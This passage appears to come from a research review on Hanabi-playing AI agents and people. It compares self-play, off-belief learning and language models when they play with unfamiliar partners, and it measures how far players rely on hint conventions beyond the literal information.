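The self-play agents used a different network design, so their scores are only roughly comparable with the others, but their fall from 24 to 2.5 with an unfamiliar partner is far too large for the design to explain. First-level agents score about three points lower than self-play agents with familiar partners, but their scores barely fall with unfamiliar ones. Fourth-level agents recover those three points, which suggests that the failure with unfamiliar partners comes from arbitrary conventions rather than from all inference beyond the literal facts.

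The method works better with some partners than with others. With an agent that used hints about numbers to mean "play this", the fourth level scored 14.46 and Other-Play scored 22.81, though that partner came from Other-Play's own training. With an agent that favoured hints about colour, the fourth level scored 21.78 and Other-Play scored 4.05. The imitation program is also only a stand-in for people. Hu and colleagues note that people, unlike their agents, can adapt to a partner and form new conventions during a game.

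### What players read into a hint

People rely heavily on conventions in Hanabi. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculated the chance that each card would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, then subtracted the actual failure rate. They proved that this gap averages zero if the shuffle is fair, there is no outside information, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

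| Whose plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| People, with the program Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| People, with the program Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| People, with the program Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

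Unlike Outer, Full and Intentional choose hints according to what they intend the person to do. People took about the same literal risks with all three programs, but the cards they played failed about twice as often with Outer as with the other two. The difference also appeared in comparisons of the same people with different partners. This looks like the mistake Milli and Dragan warned about, in which a learner finds a lesson in behaviour that contains none.

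Outer pointed to playable cards less often, which would have made its hints less useful to any reader and could explain some of the difference. Cards that no hint had pointed to give a clearer sign of misreading. When people played these cards with the three programs, 84 per cent of the plays failed, compared with the 72 per cent predicted from the literal information. Between two people, 22 per cent failed, compared with a predicted 69 per cent. The three programs date from 2017, so these figures describe how people read simple partners, not current AI systems.

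Players with a larger gap do not always score higher. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, report that fifth-level agents averaged 24.16 points, against 18.52 in the human games, though the people had the larger gap. The people's remaining advantage in conventions came mostly from an uncommon move, in which a player hints at one card to get the partner to play another. After colour hints of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for the fifth-level agents. But the people belong to an online community that publishes and teaches a system of conventions, so their results show what partners can do with an agreed code, and strangers might manage much less.

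Fukushima and Puphal also stopped the fifth-level agents from making plays that relied on particular conventions. Blocking one convention lowered the score only a little, partly because the agents made some of the blocked plays in other situations. Blocking several together lowered it by 1.84 points, compared with 0.77 for the sum of the separate reductions. An experimenter who blocked them one at a time would therefore underestimate how much the agents depended on conventions.

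*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) tests how well language models play Hanabi and how well they infer the reasons for a partner's hints. Language models may find it easier to play with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by self-play, which do far worse with strangers than with themselves. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini scored 14.9 and o4-mini scored 11.3 when each played only with copies of itself, and teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one or more copies of o4-mini scored in between. Perhaps the models had learned similar conventions from similar human writing. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and both models are from 2025, so current models may play quite differently.
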